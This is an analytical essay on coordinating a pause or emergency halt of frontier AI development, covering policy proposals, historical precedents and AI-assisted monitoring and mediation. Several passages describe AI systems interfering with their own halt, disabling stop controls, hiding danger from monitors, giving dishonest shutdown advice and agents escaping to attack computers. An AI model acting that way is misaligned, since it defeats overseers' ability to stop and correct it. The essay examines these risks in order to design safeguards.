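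Some states may refuse to join. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought a pause by American companies would not let China catch up much, partly because export controls limited its supply of chips and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. The American lead now looks thin. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that leading American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a six-month pause could use up all of it. MIRI's draft treaty would let members impose sanctions on countries that stayed out, or even sabotage their AI projects. Such threats might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power they could start the conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

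### What have companies and governments promised?

In July, employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for the capacity to slow AI, which is similar to MIRI's off switch. But signing the letter doesn't oblige them to stop work or their companies to do anything.

Dario Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the Hugging Face attack. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

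OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported giving evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably. Neither endorsement included a date or a condition for stopping.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that Congress turn five principles into law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and embedded evaluators would check that companies followed the rules. The other two principles are speed limits on AI that builds its own successors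 and a slower pace for frontier development in general. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary, says the government could block training as well as release if the risk was unacceptable.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one, and an agency could extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a reactor. Even if AI could do all the other work instantly, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year. Anthropic already applies its own 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year, but it decides for itself which research is exempt as safety work.

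Amodei's voluntary measures at least don't depend on what anyone else does. According to Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too. A company making such a pledge is like a state in the middle range of the payoff table, which will stop only if the other side does.

Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

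One proposal is to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options for the next unit of text, so lower is better. Companies could compare scores only if they used the same text and divided it into units in the same way. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of danger, because later training can make a model better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

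The essay doesn't specify a perplexity limit, a date or an enforcer. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI's one new concrete step was deciding to publish its perplexity scores over time.

The United States and China have made a more modest start. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other. But it doesn't oblige either government to halt its companies' AI development, and a government can report only the incidents it knows about.

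| Initiative | What someone has committed to do | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | An international capacity to slow AI |
| Amodei's essay and the endorsements, September | Anthropic and OpenAI: admit embedded evaluators | Coordination among companies and governments |
| US–China channel, September | Report incidents and keep talking | Any joint limit or halt |
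| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Anthropic: delay one training run and try a 14-day wait | Laws for every developer, including a 60- to 90-day wait |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, 30 November | OpenAI: publish perplexity scores | Limits on superintelligence and shared safety thresholds |

### The case against slowing down

Some critics fear the people who would control a slowdown more than they fear the technology. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never explains how to keep the regulators trustworthy. He also expects rules written around the largest companies to protect them from new competitors. Hot Air similarly argues that many of the outside auditors would have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

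We can't judge from these motives whether the danger is real, but they are a good reason not to let one company choose the auditor or define the threshold. Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, shares the concern about self-interest. He notes that Amodei's worry led him to call for slower progress but not to delay Anthropic's share offering.

A halt also delays benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, halting for years over a false alarm could lead to many preventable deaths. This is a reason to keep pauses short and review them often. The concern is weaker for a pause of a few weeks, particularly if existing medical tools remain available.

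The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cites the Chinese company Alibaba, which, shortly after a public call for a ban, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Competition between American companies creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run.

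Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That risk is a strong objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't settle whether a halt would be worthwhile if everyone joined. thezvi asks him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Such a pause would remove the fear of losing to China, but Amodei would still have other reasons to oppose it, since he thinks AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely.

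## Could people organise such a halt without help from AI?

AI could help rivals with much of the work of a joint halt, but the most capable models belong to the companies that would have to stop.

During a moratorium on training, people could keep using existing models as assistants. An emergency halt might switch off the assistants as well.

The table divides the work into six tasks and gives a rough judgement on each.

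| Task | Are people alone fast and accurate enough? | What AI could add | Main risk of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Yes for a failed test or visible damage; no for thousands of agents exchanging messages | Reading every record as it appears | People never see what the monitor overlooks |
| Judging the evidence | Often, given days; less so within hours | Finding relevant facts, including ones that members haven't shared | One wrong answer misleads the whole group |
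| Bringing people together | Yes, if they exchanged contacts and identifying codes beforehand | Translation and quick briefings | Small, if people confirm who is on the line |
| Negotiating terms | Yes over months; within days only if they have a draft | Private talks with every side at once, and suggested trade-offs | The mediator favours its developer, or leaks secrets |
| Checking compliance | Yes for counting chips; doubtful for what the chips are computing | Continuous monitoring, and inspection of secret material | Someone tampers with the monitor |
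| Carrying out the order | Yes, if people hold working controls | Finding copies on other systems | The system they are halting interferes |

### What people have managed without AI

People have organised comparable restraints with letters, telephones and meetings.

| What they agreed | From first warning to agreement | Final stage | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| To postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | 13 months | About 3 months, from the committee's meeting to its public letter | None |
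| To cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals, September 1987 (the Montreal Protocol) | 13 years | About 9 months of formal negotiation | The date of a planned conference |
| To ban most nuclear tests, August 1963 | About 9 years | 10 days of talks in Moscow | None |
| To withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, October 1962 | 12 days | 2 days | The threat of an American attack |
| To block the Conficker computer worm, March 2009 | About 4 months | A few weeks | A date written into the worm's code |

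The biologists' moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and had less than four days to decide what should replace it. The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, and most participants accepted it the next morning. But if they had not agreed, they could have kept the moratorium and met again.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also had a conference date to meet, but a later agreement would still have been useful. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the late 1990s. Governments later strengthened this to a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. Much of the thirteen-year delay before the agreement came from disputes over the evidence and a lack of substitutes, so faster reading and drafting would probably have saved little time.

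The test-ban negotiators finished in ten days because years of argument had shown them where they disagreed. They could not agree on how to inspect for underground tests, so they left those out of the treaty and banned all other nuclear tests.

Only the leaders in the Cuban crisis and the engineers fighting Conficker had a deadline that the danger itself imposed. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed an answer the next day. Official messages took so long to arrive that Moscow broadcast its acceptance by radio. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships. The two leaders had firm control of their own forces and could settle the main terms between them. That would be harder for several companies and governments.

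The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, and antivirus companies, internet registries and others formed a group to contain it. In March 2009 the group found that a new version would start seeking instructions on 1 April from a daily list of 50,000 new internet addresses. It persuaded registries around the world to block most of the addresses in time, but infected computers could also pass instructions directly to one another, and millions stayed infected. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", and Perez cites the case as a warning about voluntary cooperation.

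These examples are all at least partial successes, but people have also failed badly at checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing it. Western governments learned the programme's scale largely from defectors. AI would have been little use to inspectors, because they had no right to enter the laboratories.

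The precedents suggest that people could organise a pause or a moratorium without help from AI if their leaders wanted one. They offer less evidence that many rivals could improvise an emergency halt within hours. Even the Cuban missile crisis took twelve days to resolve, which would be too long for such a halt.

### What could AI add?

The research organisation Forethought argues for AI help in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. It thinks competition will push AI developers to race unless people become much better at coordinating, and that AI could make coordinating easier.

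One of its proposed tools is a fast facilitator, an AI system that would interview between 3 and 300 people separately, map where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until as many as possible could accept it. Groups often fail to share facts in open discussion that only one member knows, and private interviews might bring these out. People could also answer at the same time instead of waiting to speak.

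With another tool, each party would tell its own AI delegate what it wanted, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediator that kept each party's information confidential. This could help companies that would pause if others did but don't want to say so because a rival might exploit it.

Suppose company A would pause if at least one other company did. B and C each need two others, and D needs four. A mediator starts with all four and removes any company whose condition the rest can't meet. D drops out because there are only three others. A, B and C can then pause together, and they don't have to learn D's condition.

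An accountant with four sealed envelopes could do that calculation. AI would be more useful if the companies attached conditions in ordinary language, such as an exemption for safety research, and needed wording that suited them all. But neither an accountant nor an AI system can prevent bluffing. If B exaggerates and says it needs three others, it drops out once D does. C then drops out, followed by A, and a pause that all three wanted collapses. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can always make honesty the best strategy without giving up some good deals.

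It also describes AI arbitrators that could settle disputes cheaply. During a pause, an arbitrator might decide whether a rival's model was similar enough to the dangerous one that its developer had to stop too. Another proposal is a confidential monitor that would examine a company's secret records and tell the other parties only whether the company had complied. This could answer the objection that inspections give away valuable technology.

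These tools are not ready for a decision this important. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate faithfully serve its user's interests. It also warns that companies could use confidential tools to collude against the public and a small group could use them to plan a coup.

AI would most clearly save time in monitoring. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At thirty seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read them. If an AI monitor wrongly flagged 1% as suspicious, the person could read those 700 in about six hours. They would also need to read any genuine warnings the monitor caught, and they would never see the ones it missed. Simple rules could catch some dangers without AI, for example by alerting staff whenever supposedly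 isolated agents communicate at all.

### Do people decide better with AI?

The broadest evidence is in *AutoAnalysis*, where Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it.

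However, 171 of the results also measured how well AI did alone. In those, people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone (an effect size of −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, most of which used older kinds of AI.

People gained more from AI when they divided the work with it. This favours giving AI a specific job over asking it for a general opinion. But the studies in which people did this may have differed in other ways, and results varied widely. AI agents also carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

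Letting AI decide alone whenever it is the better judge would be a poor rule for halting AI, even though these averages, taken literally, might support it. A system's accuracy on ordinary tasks doesn't show that it would give honest advice about shutting itself down.

Experiments on group discussion are more relevant. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to examine what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

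The chatbot groups' discussions then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups' and 0.27 higher than the writing groups'. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. But Li and colleagues measured qualities such as respect and justification, and a respectful, well-argued discussion can still end in the wrong decision. They also used the same AI model to guide the participants and to score the discussions, although they compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample by hand.

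People who had talked to the chatbot tended to change their minds before the group met, while the others tended to change theirs during the discussion. If every member of a real group consulted the same chatbot first, it could shift all their opinions before anyone could object. Li's chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, but a compromised system might ignore such instructions.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether AI could help angry people reach a deal. Each of 164 people played a seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a customer played by an AI system. The seller had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator.

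| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Inexperienced human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Compared with having no mediator, the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing failures by about 25 percentage points to increasing them by about 11. The AI mediator did reduce the negative emotions in sellers' messages, at least as rated by another AI model. It also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

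Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which rival companies might conceal or misstate. Hale and Gratch also note that they didn't test trained mediators or disputes between two people. Their study is therefore some evidence that AI can propose compromises, but it doesn't establish that AI makes agreement more likely.

In another experiment, groups of three divided money among charities. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports that participants were, on average, as satisfied without an AI facilitator as with one using either of two strategies. They felt very slightly less heard with the facilitator.

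Much of this research follows the "Habermas machine", an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. The machine drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members criticised the leading one, and the machine revised it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

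The groups that used the Habermas machine had no danger to assess and no deadline. A statement that everyone likes may also rest on a shared mistake. And as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, such a system speeds up the mediator's work but still requires participants to read, write and return. If a minister needs ten minutes to understand a proposal, drafting it in one second instead of five minutes only cuts the total from fifteen minutes to about ten.

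### Can people trust the adviser?

Developers may come to depend on AI to judge whether AI is dangerous. Perez quotes Anthropic's policy, which says that once AI can automate research, "AI systems might be responsible for much of the research and analysis" behind risk assessments. The policy also says that such systems might be good at deception, and recommends very high standards of evidence. Perez considers those standards a poor safeguard against a system that can obscure the evidence.

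An AI system could also influence a decision openly, by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

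Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to charity.

Most of the debaters returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying how it would have answered, but they still did worse than the AI. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters had done. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. A group deciding on a halt could set similar limits on an AI adviser, but would lose some of the speed that made the adviser attractive.

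The researchers told the models to persuade, so these experiments don't show that AI would try to talk people out of a shutdown. Specialists with their own evidence might be harder to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it didn't disappear. Someone could also use a persuasive system to cause a false halt, for example to damage a competitor.

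AI can mislead people even without trying to persuade them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did badly. In a study of recruiters, those with a better AI system examined job applications less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. But people also ignore good advice from AI, and telling them to be more sceptical could make that mistake more common.

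Deference to a shared adviser can make a group less reliable even if the adviser is more accurate than its members. The five people described earlier, who each recognise 90% of real dangers and vote by majority, miss 0.9% of dangers when they judge independently. If they all have the same AI adviser, which recognises 95%, and each follows it 70% of the time, each person's success rate rises to 93.5%. But the group misses 4.4% of dangers, about five times as many, because the adviser's mistakes usually mislead most of the members at once.

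The group would do better to vote before seeing the AI's advice and treat the AI as a separate alarm. If either the majority or the AI could order a halt, and their errors were independent, the group would miss 0.04% of dangers. If the AI raised the alarm in 5% of safe cases, false halts would rise from 0.9% to 5.8%.

The judgements may not be independent here either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and AI can make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, so agreement among three of them may be weaker evidence than it seems.

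### How do language models behave in a crisis?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing imaginary countries in a nuclear crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw.

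This result is worrying for anyone who wants AI to advise on a joint halt, in which each side must give something up and accept some risk that the other will cheat. Human players of Cold War games, by contrast, were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but the games differed in too many ways to attribute this difference to the players alone.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. The experts and models made fairly similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on the model and the instructions. In the simulated discussions, the players agreed with one another too readily. A group that used such a simulation to look for objections to its plan might not find many.

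These experiments all had models play leaders, and developers have since replaced the models they used. When Hale and Gratch had a model mediate instead, it suggested many compromises, so a model's conduct in one role is weak evidence of how it would behave in another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation and arms control, and the latter is closer to what negotiators of a halt would need to know.

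### Keeping a path that works without AI

People can use AI for particular tasks without making the halt depend on it. An AI monitor could search records and show staff the original messages. An AI mediator could suggest wording for human negotiators to check. People would make the decisions and could finish every essential step if the AI became unavailable.

Perez proposes several safeguards of this kind. Equipment under an AI agent's control would have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use. The authority that supervises AI would have a plan for acting without the systems it might order stopped. The means of checking and enforcing a stop order would work independently of the agent, so that the agent could not disable the controls or decide whether to obey. The check matters because a system that stops for anyone with a plausible message is easy to sabotage.

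Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to provide a minimum service without AI, such as assessing urgent patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. This would make a halt less harmful, so people could justify ordering one on weaker evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a related reason for such backups: essential institutions that depend on the same models may all fail together.

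Some harm would still happen before anyone could act. Perez would therefore delay certain irreversible actions, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. This would give people more time to intervene, which may be as useful as helping them act faster. He would make exceptions where the delay itself would be dangerous.

Perez wants institutions to keep essential records offline and test that they can restore them. They should also rehearse the halt, because people may lose skills they no longer use. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the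 decline.

A useful drill would start without warning, and staff would run it without AI. They would have to reach the other companies, confirm who was speaking, examine raw evidence and practise the shutdown on a test system. If a step took six hours when the plan allowed one, they could prepare more of it in advance, give someone authority to pause the activity before the step was finished, or accept that they needed AI for it. If they used AI, they would want a model from an organisation with no stake in the decision, and a rule that the activity stops if the model fails.

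None of the experiments described above compared groups making a halt decision with and without AI, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A trial could give teams the same simulated emergency with no AI, with a reliable assistant, or with one that sometimes hid the danger. Some teams should also lose their assistant halfway through. Researchers would record missed halts, false halts and the time each team took.
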